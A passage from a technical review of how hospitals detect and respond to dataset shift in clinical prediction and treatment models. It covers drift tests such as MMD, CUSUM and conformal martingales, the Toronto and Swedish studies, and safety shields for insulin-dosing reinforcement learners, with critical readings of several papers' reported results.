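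If a hospital tested 91 independent covariates at the 5% level, it would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. It can reduce that chance by dividing the 5% by 91, but each test is then less likely to detect a real change. Testing one covariate at a time also misses changes in how covariates combine. If a software fault attached kidney readings to the wrong patients, the distributions of age and kidney readings would both stay the same, but older patients would no longer tend to have the worse readings.

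Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records. The analyst chooses a similarity function k that is near 1 for two nearly identical patients and near 0 for very different ones, then calculates

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy measures how much earlier and recent patients differ, using a function k that scores the similarity of two patients. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the average is 0.6 within each group and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4. If the populations are the same, the result is 0 apart from chance. To see how large a result chance could produce, the analyst shuffles the labels "earlier" and "recent" many times and recalculates. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as large as the real one.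 The test depends on the choice of k, because a function that treats everyone over 60 as alike won't detect a move from 65 to 85.

In a classifier test, the analyst trains a machine learning classifier to tell earlier patient records from recent ones, then scores it on records it hasn't seen. On the imaginary ward, with equal numbers of earlier and recent patients, the best possible classifier would use age and be right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The analyst can also check which covariates the classifier relied on, since the difference it found is sometimes trivial, such as a new format for wristband numbers.

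Another way to avoid testing 91 covariates is to run every patient through the model that predicts outcomes and compare only the predictions. Changes that the model ignores then raise no alarm, which is convenient if they don't matter. But if the model treats 75-year-olds and 85-year-olds alike, the comparison would miss an influx of 85-year-olds. An online learner's predictions for identical patients also change at every update, so the hospital would have to keep a frozen copy of the model for monitoring.

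### Testing every day

All of these tests are designed to be run once. A hospital that tests at the 5% level every day for a month has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, and should expect 18 in a year. Many monitoring systems use a rolling window, in which today's test shares most of its patients with yesterday's. False alarms then come in runs, but the average number of days with an alarm is the same. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adds that nobody knows in advance how many patients it will take to detect a given shift. Testing again as more patients arrive requires a correction, which reduces power.

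The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is built for data that arrive one case at a time. Let z be a patient's age in standard deviations above the old mean. After each patient, the hospital updates a running total:

S ← max(0, S + z − k)

The detector raises an alarm when its running total S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, a Toronto patient aged 87 adds 0.5 to S and one of average age subtracts 0.5. S never falls below zero, so a long run of younger patients can't push it low enough to delay a later alarm.

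The allowance k should be about half the shift that the hospital wants to catch. The next table compares two charts for Toronto's ages. Both raise a false alarm about once in 19,000 patients, or every 16 months at forty patients a day. The figures come from a standard approximation that assumes ages follow a bell curve.

| Chart | Patients to detect a 21.6-year jump | Patients to detect a 3-year rise |
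|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 8 | 14 | 2,400 |
| k = 0.077, h = 34.4 | 34 | 380 |

The second chart looks like the better choice, since the extra 20 patients are half a day's admissions. A hospital can also run both, but it will get more false alarms. To detect a drop in age, the hospital needs another chart with the sign of z reversed. The same formula works for outcomes if z measures how much worse a patient did than the model predicted, but the chart can then use only patients whose outcomes are known.

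### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM needs to know what normal data look like, including their spread. Conformal test martingales need only the assumption that, if nothing has changed, the order in which patients arrive carries no information. They work like this:

1. Give each patient a strangeness score, such as the distance to the most similar earlier patient.
2. Calculate p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
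3. Start with one unit of imaginary money and bet on each p before seeing it. The bet multiplies the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches c units.

Choosing ε = −1 bets on small values of p, which indicate unusual patients. A p of 0.1 then multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the population hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1 whatever the bettor does, so no strategy has an expected profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching c units to 1/c. With c = 100, the hospital has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it monitors. This guarantee slows detection, because a single bet can multiply the money by at most 1.5. Even in the most extreme influx, the alarm takes at least 12 patients.

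A betting test can also miss the shift. If new patients are added to the comparison group, 83-year-olds gradually stop looking unusual and the test stops accumulating evidence of a change.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses a variant called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It adds up how much the money has grown since each earlier patient, so losses from before the shift don't have to be won back. In exchange, it guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c patients. With c = 20,000, the average wait is at least 500 days on a ward with forty admissions a day.

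### Tolerating mild shifts

Ordinary martingales raise an alarm at any lasting change, even a harmless one. For example, they would do so if the imaginary ward admitted more people in their late fifties, for whom it has plenty of records. To avoid such alarms, Prinster and colleagues apply importance weights to the old records in step 2 and use a classifier to keep the weights up to date. The weighted monitor scores patients by how far the model's prediction was from the actual outcome. An alarm then means either that outcomes have changed for patients with the same covariates, or that the weights don't match the new mix of patients.

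A second monitor runs beside it and looks only at covariates. At first the main monitor uses equal weights, and it switches to estimated ones when the covariate monitor passes a threshold. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

| Covariate monitor | Weighted monitor | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
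| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis from age. An influx of young adults is the mild case, an influx of people much older than the training population is the extreme one, and a new microbe that is especially severe in children is a concept shift. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, make the same argument about models that read scans. The table has a gap, however. An influx of patients from nursing homes changes the recorded ages and, if nobody records frailty, also the outcomes at each age. Both monitors would raise the alarm, and someone using the table would attribute it to age alone.

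In one experiment, 3,000 people from an American survey of medical spending arrived one at a time, and the mix of people changed after the first 500. The model's prediction ranges were meant to contain 90% of outcomes, and they still did after the change. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway. The weighted one did not, and its prediction ranges became narrower. In another experiment, with increasingly corrupted photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm at the two milder levels of corruption but did at the most severe.

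For concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues compared their weighted monitor with one that tracks the model's errors directly, from Podkopaev and Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). With the lifetime false-alarm rate set to 1%, the weighted monitor needed 116 cases to detect the shift in the spending data, while the error-tracking monitor needed 537. Under the looser Shiryaev–Roberts type of guarantee, the advantage mostly shrank, to 102 cases against 111 on the spending data, and it disappeared on bicycle rentals (156 against 154). All these delays assume that outcomes are known at once, so a ward with 30-day outcomes has to add a month.

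The guarantee also requires that each new record not depend on the order of earlier records, though it may depend on which records came before. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition. The fifth adds it and gives a three-observation counterexample showing that the theorem fails without it. The correction doesn't affect the experiments, but an online learner could violate the condition. If its policy is trained mainly on recent cases, the treatments it chooses and the outcomes that follow depend on the order of past patients.

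The weights work poorly at ages with no earlier patients. On the imaginary ward, 83-year-olds are so much more common than before that an accurate classifier would give the new patient more weight than all the old records combined. The p-value would then be nearly random, and the bettor could win nothing from it. The covariate monitor is the safer guide for patients at these ages. The weighted monitor did raise the alarm in Prinster and colleagues' simulated older population, presumably because the estimated weights were less extreme.

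### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues ran the most extensive test on hospital records, using data from 143,049 patients admitted between January 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network used 91 covariates, including laboratory tests, scans, transfusions and admission details, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, but it didn't choose treatments. To detect shifts, the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the network's predictions for two groups of patients. They chose this combination because it did best on artificial shifts, which they created by adding random noise to the data or swapping covariates.

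They then compared groups of real patients. Men and women showed no significant shift. Among people under 65, the shift grew as age fell. The mean age on these wards was nearly 68, so young adults were the unusual patients, and the age results can't show how well the detector would catch an influx of older ones. The detector also found shifts for patients arriving from nursing homes and from other acute hospitals, which is closer to the problem.

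It also found that models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way around. Patients at the community hospitals were about 1.8 times as likely to have come from a nursing home, which may partly explain this. For patients aged 65 or older, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing.

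The detector caught some changes in laboratory testing but missed others. It did not detect the switch to the high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals in February 2015. At another hospital, it detected a change in how many tests doctors ordered for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. Accuracy then fell for several groups of patients, including those with respiratory diseases, for whom AUROC dropped by 0.12. The article dates the BNP and D-dimer changes to 2015 and 2018 but is inconsistent about which test changed in which year.

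An abrupt change that lasts a few weeks can disappear in an average over several months. When Subasri and colleagues compared the pandemic as a whole with the years before, their detector found no shift. When they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. They chose 14 days because the average stay was just under two weeks.

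In the pandemic comparison, people aged 65 and over made up almost exactly the same share of patients in both periods, so it was not an example of a population growing older. The mix of diagnoses changed much more, and diseases of the digestive system became about twice as common.

A 14-day window also delays detection, because on the first day of a shift only one in fourteen of its patients comes from the new population. On a ward with forty admissions a day and Toronto's spread of ages, the window would hold 560 patients. It would take about two days to show a 21.6-year jump in age, a delay that hardly matters, and eleven days to show a three-year rise.

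### Updating when the detector raises an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also used the detector's alarms to trigger retraining of the network. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, they compared this with retraining at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days and with no retraining. Retraining after an alarm did best, and its best settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01, a test on 1,000 hospital stays, and two periods of 120 and 60 days. The 120 days are probably the amount of data used in each update, and the 60 days an allowance for outcomes that arrive late. The article says that updating "every 120 days" worked best, but its methods describe updates triggered by alarms and trained on 7 to 270 days of recent data.

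The strict threshold makes sense because the simulation covered 550 days. Daily tests at the 5% level would have produced about 27 false alarms even with no shift, compared with five or six at the 1% level. Training the network longer at each update made it forget what it had learned earlier, and training it on a selected part of the new cases was worse than using all of them.

The main result is that updating the network raised its AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged, which is hard to believe. In ordinary testing, the network's AUROC for the diagnostic groups the article reports was between 0.75 and 0.87. If the updated network reached 0.87 in the pandemic, the unchanged one must have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Even if the updated network were perfect, the unchanged one would have scored 0.56. The other shifts in the study lowered the AUROC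 by at most 0.26, and only for particular groups of patients. Such a large drop would have been the study's most important finding, yet Subasri and colleagues don't discuss one. A misplaced decimal point is more likely, because training on all seven hospitals together, another of their remedies, raised the AUROC by 0.04. The article's text gives the difference without the two AUROCs behind it, so the true gain remains uncertain.

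The comparison also appears to contain leakage. Subasri and colleagues tuned the threshold, the sample size, the two periods and the length of training, but they describe no separate tuning period and seem to have used the same 18 months that supplied the final score. Picking the best of several settings on the test data can't produce a gain of 0.44, but it could easily produce a small advantage for alarm-triggered updating over a fixed schedule. They kept the years separate in the original training, which used only data up to 2018.

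### Unfamiliar patients and changed codes

Some detectors judge patients one at a time. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data and flags new patients who fall outside it. Jones and Farrow (2025), in *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*, trained one on measurements of breast tumours from 569 patients. They then simulated tumours centred slightly beyond the smallest and the largest in the data, with three levels of random noise and 10,000 records at each level. The machine flagged 99.7% of the records at the lowest noise level, 95.1% at the middle one and 91.5% at the highest.

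This was an easy test, because the simulated tumours were centred outside the range of the data. Jones and Farrow didn't try the machine on new ordinary patients, so the study has no false alarm rate. The method also can't detect a change in proportions. If a ward has always had a few patients in their eighties and suddenly has many, they all fall inside the boundary.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) give evidence from real records that shifts in unlabelled data go with changes in accuracy. They used the records of more than 40,000 patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. They measured how much the patients' data differed between each pair of years, then drew a map on which similar years lie close together. They also trained a model on each year to predict deaths in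 hospital, tested each model on all twelve years, and drew a second map of how the models performed. The years fell into matching groups on both maps, and the link between the maps was statistically significant.

The break between the groups came when the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Grouping the codes into broad chapters had not removed the effect. The largest shift in twelve years was thus a change in how diagnoses were coded, and an alarm about the patient population would have misled staff. The study is weaker support for an early-warning system than its title suggests. It has one big break and twelve yearly points, whose dates may be off by a year because the database disguises them. Anything else that changed around 2015 would show the same association with the break. The concept shift analysis also used recorded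 deaths, which a ward would not have in time for an early warning.

### Shifts that do no harm

A hospital that responded to every detected shift would waste much of its effort. Amoukou and colleagues generated 7,273 shifts in four datasets on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They first removed most of the training data on one side of a covariate, so that the models would do badly there, then brought those cases back. Even so, a test with access to the true errors detected a rise in average error in only 17% of the shifts. A test for an increase in large errors detected one in 41%.

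Larger samples make the problem worse, because a test on covariates will eventually detect any difference, however small. With Toronto's ages, a three-month rise in the mean becomes detectable after about 48,000 patients, but it is too small to justify retraining a treatment policy.

If outcomes are available, the hospital can monitor the model's errors instead of the covariates. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas keeps a running average of the errors, with a lower confidence limit that is valid at every moment, and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the original error rate plus a tolerance. The hospital sets the tolerance beforehand, based on how much deterioration it considers worth acting on.

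Amoukou and colleagues extend the idea to patients whose outcomes are unknown. They train a second model to estimate how large the first model's error will be for each patient, then choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones in the old data. They then track the share of new patients whose estimated error is above the cut-off. The second model can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to put most patients in roughly the right order. In the tests with generated shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead caught 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On American census data from different states and years, the method caught 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 cases after the change.

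The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the second model doesn't misclassify small errors as large ones more often after the shift than before it. No comparable guarantee covers harm that the second model misses. On the imaginary ward, it would have learned from errors on people aged 61 or younger, so its estimate for an 83-year-old would be an extrapolation, just like the prediction it is supposed to check.

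Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use that lack of information to detect a change in the patients. They train extra classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the old data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new cases. If the classifiers can disagree far more on new patients than on old ones, the old data evidently don't determine the right predictions for the new patients. The test works with as few as ten new cases. It suits the ward with the straight and the bent line, provided that the classifiers can fit curves as well as straight lines. If they could fit only straight lines, they would agree at 83 and the test would miss the change.

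These methods focus on the accuracy of predictions, but choosing treatments well depends on ranking the drugs correctly. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of 83-year-olds will recover on drug A and the true figure is 26%. About 32 patients with known outcomes would give an 80% chance of detecting the error. But if the policy gives A to all of them, their outcomes don't show how well drug B works. A policy that has stopped exploring needs an alarm to start collecting evidence about B, and a covariate monitor can raise one a month before the first 30-day outcome. Learners like Suk and Kpotufe's don't need the alarm because they automatically become more cautious with unfamiliar patients.

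## Protecting patients while the learner catches up

By the earlier estimate, a hospital with forty admissions a day needs about two months to establish that another drug has become better by 8 percentage points. Around 2,400 patients arrive in that time, and many may get the wrong drug. The hospital can restrict the learner's policy, stop using it, or check each recommendation before acting on it. All these protections rest on assumptions about patients, and an influx of older people can break those assumptions too.

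### Limits written for younger patients

The simplest protection is a list of fixed limits, like the allowed ranges for vital signs in the system of Qin and colleagues. When patients become older, these limits can take effect too rarely or too often. A common rule of thumb estimates maximum heart rate as 220 minus age. By that estimate, a rule that stops a drug at 145 beats a minute, 85% of the maximum for a 50-year-old, would never take effect in an 80-year-old, whose maximum is 140. A rule that withholds a drug when the kidneys' filtering rate is below 60 would affect few healthy 50-year-olds but many 80-year-olds, including some who would do well on a smaller dose.

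The right limit also depends on which harm matters more. In diabetes, too much insulin causes dangerously low blood glucose. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reviews the current glucose targets. Under the guidelines, most adults should spend over 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL and under 4% below 70. For frail older people, 50% in range is acceptable, but time below range should be under 1%. A pump that keeps low-glucose time at 3% therefore meets the usual target but is at three times the limit for a frail 85-year-old.

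### Falling back to standard care

When a monitor raises an alarm, the hospital can switch the learner off and return to standard care, but this is safer only if standard care suits the new patients better than the learner's guess. On the imaginary ward, suppose the learner gives drug B below age 54 and drug A above, and standard care is drug B. The hospital returns to B for everyone over 61, the ages missing from its records. Among the 1,200 patients who arrive before the first 30-day outcome, about 72 fewer recover than under the learner if the straight line continues, and about 14 more recover if it bends. Switching back also produces no data on drug A in the patients for whom the hospital most needs it.

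Someone may have chosen the fallback setting for a different patient, or for the same patient when younger. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of type 1 diabetes in the young, describes pumps that stop insulin for up to two hours when glucose is low, then resume at the programmed rate, which can cause another low if it caused the first.

### Policies trained to expect change

Designers can also prepare the policy itself. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues did this for their simulated prostate cancer patients, where a policy decides each month whether to give the drug abiraterone. They drew 32 versions of the tumour with altered growth and competition, then trained policies against an adversary, a second program that picks the version that hurts the policy most. The adversary picked the version in 10%, 25% or 50% of the training months, and the version was random in the rest.

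The table gives the average number of months before the disease progressed in 1,000 virtual patients. The robust policy is the one trained with the adversary in control for 25% of the months:

| Treatment | Tumours as expected | Versions change at random | Adversary picks in 25% of months | Adversary picks every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 50.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 |
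| Robust policy | 48.8 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 23.3 |
| Clinical trial's fixed rule | 29.6 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 11.7 |
| Continuous drug (standard care) | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

The robust policies lost between 1.6 and 2.2 months, or 3% to 4%, when the tumours behaved as expected. The fixed rule pauses the drug when a blood marker halves and resumes it when the marker returns to its starting value. Under the strongest shift, this rule did worse than standard care. It led 65% of patients to progress more than three months earlier than they would have on continuous treatment, compared with 29% under the ordinary learned policy and fewer than 1% under the robust ones.

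Part of this advantage arose because the policies were tested on the same 32 versions they had trained on. On 32 new versions, with the adversary choosing every month, the robust policies lasted only 2 to 3 months longer than the ordinary one. When the adversary chose in 25% of the months, the advantage was still over 7 months.

Caution reduced performance far more in Mo and colleagues' example, where a cautious linear rule fell 37% short in the original population. Unlike that rule, the cancer policies have the advantage of using each patient's whole history of monthly blood tests, and they can change treatment as the tumour responds. A ward that chooses one drug at admission can't adjust in this way. The altered tumours also don't represent older patients, so preparing a policy for a change in age could reduce performance by quite a different amount.

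### Referring unfamiliar patients to a doctor

A hospital can keep using the policy for familiar patients and refer unfamiliar ones to a doctor. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) recommends referral when the estimated benefit of treatment is too uncertain, or when doctors almost always gave similar patients the same treatment, so the records contain no real comparison.

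On the imaginary ward, a rule that refers patients only when the better drug is in doubt could miss those who most need referral. At age 83, the straight-line model's confidence interval for drug B's benefit excluded zero, so the rule would approve drug A, which is the wrong drug if the true trend bends. Referring every patient older than anyone in the records would catch these cases, but it would mean referring 24 of the 40 patients who arrive each day.

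General detectors of unfamiliar patients are poor at detecting differences in age. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested 24 of them on two databases of intensive-care records. They treated patients over 70 as the familiar group and everyone younger as unfamiliar, the reverse of an influx of older people. When one familiar patient was paired with one unfamiliar patient, the best detector gave the unfamiliar patient the higher strangeness score in 52% of pairs in one database and 57% in the other, where guessing gives 50%. Many patients of 65 do resemble patients of 75, so part of this failure may be harmless. But the detectors also use hundreds of numbers, since each repeated measurement contributed 42 of them, and they can easily miss a difference in one covariate.

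The networks' confidence was sometimes misleading. Several detectors easily distinguished the two databases, but a simple network trained on one database was more confident about patients from the other in 87% of pairs. A referral rule based on that confidence would tend to send the familiar patients to the doctor and keep the unfamiliar ones. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, had already found that almost all uncertainty methods failed to identify clinically relevant groups of unfamiliar patients.

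Another approach trains a model to decide when to refer a case, which ties the decision to the training population. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared this approach with uncertainty scores on a large set of eye data and concluded that the scores may be the more promising choice when the data change. The scores still need checking on the new patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease with prediction sets, which should contain the right answer for a chosen share of patients. The sets came close to that share on the original data, but on a very different group of hospital patients they contained the right answer only 21% to 25% of the time. The study presents this as a stress test, not an estimate of performance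 in a clinic.

Referral can also affect the doctor's judgement. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. A ward that refers 24 patients a day would tell doctors with each referral that the model had abstained, while they are already coping with an influx.

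### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

Safe reinforcement learning tries to build protection into training. The learner maximises its reward while a separate safety cost stays within a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ · rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the safety cost, and E is the average over the training patients, so the limit does not cover other patients.

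Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. Their simulator, GlucoSim, models how glucose and insulin move through the body in type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes, a policy recommends an insulin dose, a meal, both or neither. The policy receives sensor readings and recent doses and meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or rate of absorption.

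The 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. For each age group and type of diabetes, Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe-learning algorithms on a single patient, for the equivalent of about 48 years of treatment. They then tested the resulting 72 policies for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in the same group.

Seven of the eight algorithms had kept the training patient's glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time. On the new patients, this fell to 74% to 78%, a drop of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. All seven met the study's safety criteria on the training patients, but none did on the new ones. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, never learned to control glucose, keeping the training patient in range 37% of the time and the new patients 39%.

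Kwon and colleagues call this loss the safety generalisation gap. The study didn't train policies directly on the other nine patients for comparison, so some of the loss may arise because the training patients were easier to treat. Training on one patient is also an extreme case. When Xie and colleagues trained policies on a broad range of invented tumours, the policies did as well on 32 tumours fitted to real patients as policies trained on variations of those 32.

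### Forecasting the result of a dose

To protect the new patients, Kwon and colleagues added a filter between the policy and the patient, which they call a predictive shield:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the filter pushes the policy towards 15 grams of carbohydrate and away from insulin, without making a forecast.
2. Between 60 and 80, the forecasts are off and the policy acts alone. In this range, small errors had made the filter recommend rescue meals over and over.
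3. Above 80, the filter takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts glucose over the next two hours.
4. It makes a pair much less likely if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper limit set somewhat below 180.

The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned a set of common glucose patterns. For each patient, it finds the weighted mix of patterns that best fits their recent readings, so it adjusts to a new patient without retraining.

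The filter comes with a guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than a margin ε during the two hours. If the filter permits an action only when the forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then with the same probability

true glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ 70

Kwon and colleagues set ε to 10, about twice the forecast's typical error in their main test. The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the assumption about forecast errors. Their filter is also looser than the theorem, since it penalizes risky actions but doesn't forbid them. It doesn't make forecasts for doses the policy was unlikely to choose, so if every likely dose looks dangerous, the penalties push the choice towards these unchecked doses.

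### What the filter gained, and a fixed rule that did harm

The filter recovered much of the loss for most algorithms. Averaged over the three kinds of diabetes, it recovered 8.9 of the 10.1 points lost by PPO-Lag, which penalises unsafe behaviour more heavily whenever the policy exceeds its limit, but only 4.0 of the 12.7 points lost by another algorithm, FOCOPS. The paper's headline gains of 13 to 14 points apply to the two best cases in type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points, which is consistent with averaging only the six algorithms that improved; the average across all eight is 4.5.

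Kwon and colleagues also tested a fixed rule modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces a rescue meal below 70, and forces a correction dose above 250 if little insulin is still active. These are the results in type 1 diabetes for PPO-Lag and for CPO, which restricts each training update to keep the expected safety cost within its limit:

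| Policy and protection | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag alone | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag with fixed rule | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag with filter | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| CPO alone | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO with fixed rule | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO with filter | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |

The fixed rule prevented lows but led to many more highs. A forced correction could overshoot and cause a low, which triggered a rescue meal that sent glucose back up. Kwon and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one by the usual targets, but the comparison changes under the targets for frail older people. Both protections keep glucose in range far more than half the time, and for CPO the fixed rule leaves a third as many lows as the filter. The better protection could therefore change with the patients' age, even if both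 behaved as before.

The filter did little for PCPO because it can only adjust what the policy proposes, and in type 2 diabetes without a pump, the fixed rule helped PCPO slightly more than the filter did. In that group, the filter also made glucose more variable for three algorithms, probably because its rescue meals caused sudden rises. When simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, the gains were 2 to 5 points. Those figures are somewhat optimistic because Kwon and colleagues chose the strength of the filter's penalty using the same results they report.

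### Forecasts that are wrong about the new patients

This experiment tests new patients only within an age group, and the simulator has no older adults. Physiology in the simulator does vary with age. The virtual children weigh 36 kg on average and the adults 86 kg, and the children's bodies produce about 18% more glucose per kilogram. But the experiment never used a policy trained on adults to treat a child, and the paper describes separate training data for each age group's forecasts. If incoming patients suddenly became older, the filter would be using forecasts learned from younger patients.

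The appendix contains a hint of what could then happen. It gives the average forecast error on unseen test data, in mg/dL:

| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

These errors are roughly 3 to 11 times the average of 2.8 in the paper's main test, a difference that the paper doesn't explain. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the forecast for a child with type 1 diabetes is too high by more than the margin of 10 about 40% of the time, even at a single moment. A 95% guarantee would take a margin of about 62, so the filter would have to keep every forecast both above 132 and below 118, which is impossible. The filter may still help these children, since a rough forecast can rule out the worst doses, but the published gains are averaged over all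 three age groups, so they don't show whether it did.

Simpler devices have better evidence from real patients. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found ten randomised trials of pumps that stop insulin when glucose reaches a threshold or is forecast to reach it soon. Galeano and colleagues describe a later trial in 82 people aged 65 to 86, in which stopping insulin based on a forecast reduced the time spent below 70 from 2.57% to 1.67%. So forecasts can protect older people, at least those who can manage a pump. Trials have often excluded frail patients, and even 1.67% is above the target for them.

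Forecasts may also run too high for frail patients in particular, and that error breaks the guarantee. Paracetamol can falsely raise some sensors' readings. Manufacturers have not adequately tested the sensors in people with severely reduced kidney function, which is common in old age. The policy and the forecasts in GlucoSim also use the time and size of the next scheduled meal. A frail person with little appetite may not eat that meal, so there is no food to match the insulin already given for it.

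A two-hour forecast can be checked after two hours, whereas a recovery takes 30 days to measure. A hospital could run the filter for the first 20 older patients without letting it influence any dose. One day would give 240 separate forecasts to compare with finger-prick blood tests rather than sensor readings, since the sensor and the forecast may be wrong in the same direction. Staff could then set a margin for that age group, or leave the dosing to doctors if no margin works.

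## Recovering: reweighting, retraining and resetting

Filters and referrals protect patients for a while, but the learner learns nothing about 80-year-olds from them. On the first day of an influx, the hospital has the outcomes of earlier patients but only the covariates of the new ones, whose outcomes arrive weeks later. Some remedies need only the data available on the first day, and the rest need the new patients' outcomes.

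### Reweighting the old records

Importance weighting makes the old records resemble the new population by counting some of them more than others. The weight of a record with covariates x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If 70-year-olds were 2% of the earlier population and are 6% of the new one, each earlier record of a 70-year-old gets a weight of 3. Calculating these weights requires no outcomes from the new patients.

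With many covariates, the two densities are hard to estimate directly, so analysts usually train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and convert its answer into a weight:

w(x) = [P(new | x) / P(old | x)] · (n_old / n_new)

The last factor corrects for the different numbers of old and new records. Suppose the classifier was trained on 10,000 old records and 1,000 new ones, and it estimates a 1 in 11 chance that a 55-year-old's record is new. The odds are 0.1, and multiplying by 10 (10,000/1,000) gives a weight of 1, so 55-year-olds are as common among the new patients as among the old.

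Uneven weights waste data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average of the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If one of a hundred records has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about four, compared with a hundred when all the weights are equal.

On the imaginary ward, patients' ages ranged from 25 to 61 before the influx and range from 47 to 83 after it. Ages 47 to 61 are as common after the influx as before, so the 40% of earlier patients in that range keep a weight of 1, and the other 60% get a weight of 0. This leaves 4,000 of the 10,000 earlier records and widens the 95% margin of error for the average difference between the drugs from about 2 points to 3.

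That loss is small compared with the gap in the old records, which include no patients comparable to the 60% of new patients who are over 61. In the 47-to-61 group, the drugs are equally good on average, so the reweighted records show a tie. But across the whole new population, drug A is ahead by 6 points if the straight line continues, and drug B is ahead by about 1 point if the line bends.

If the old records covered every kind of new patient, the true weights would average 1. Here they average 0.4 because 60% of new patients have no counterpart in the old records. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 hides this warning sign. The classifier can also obscure it, since a logistic regression on age, trained on equal numbers of earlier and new patients, can't reproduce a jump from 0 to 1. Its weights rise smoothly from 0.2 at age 47 to 4.4 at 61, which reduces the effective sample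 size to about 2,700.

### The Swedish heart patients

Elayan and colleagues tested reweighting on data from 166,394 heart attack survivors in a Swedish registry. Their models used age, sex, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat, body mass index, kidney function and how well the heart pumped to predict who would have a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. Only 351 people (0.21%) did.

They split the patients by age into an "old" and a "new" population, in two ways. In the partial split, the old population was aged 18 to 80 and the new one 57 to 103, much like the ward. In the complete split, the old population was over 75 and the new one 75 or younger, so the new patients were the younger ones. (One table in the article swaps the labels of the two splits, but the text and the weights agree on this version.)

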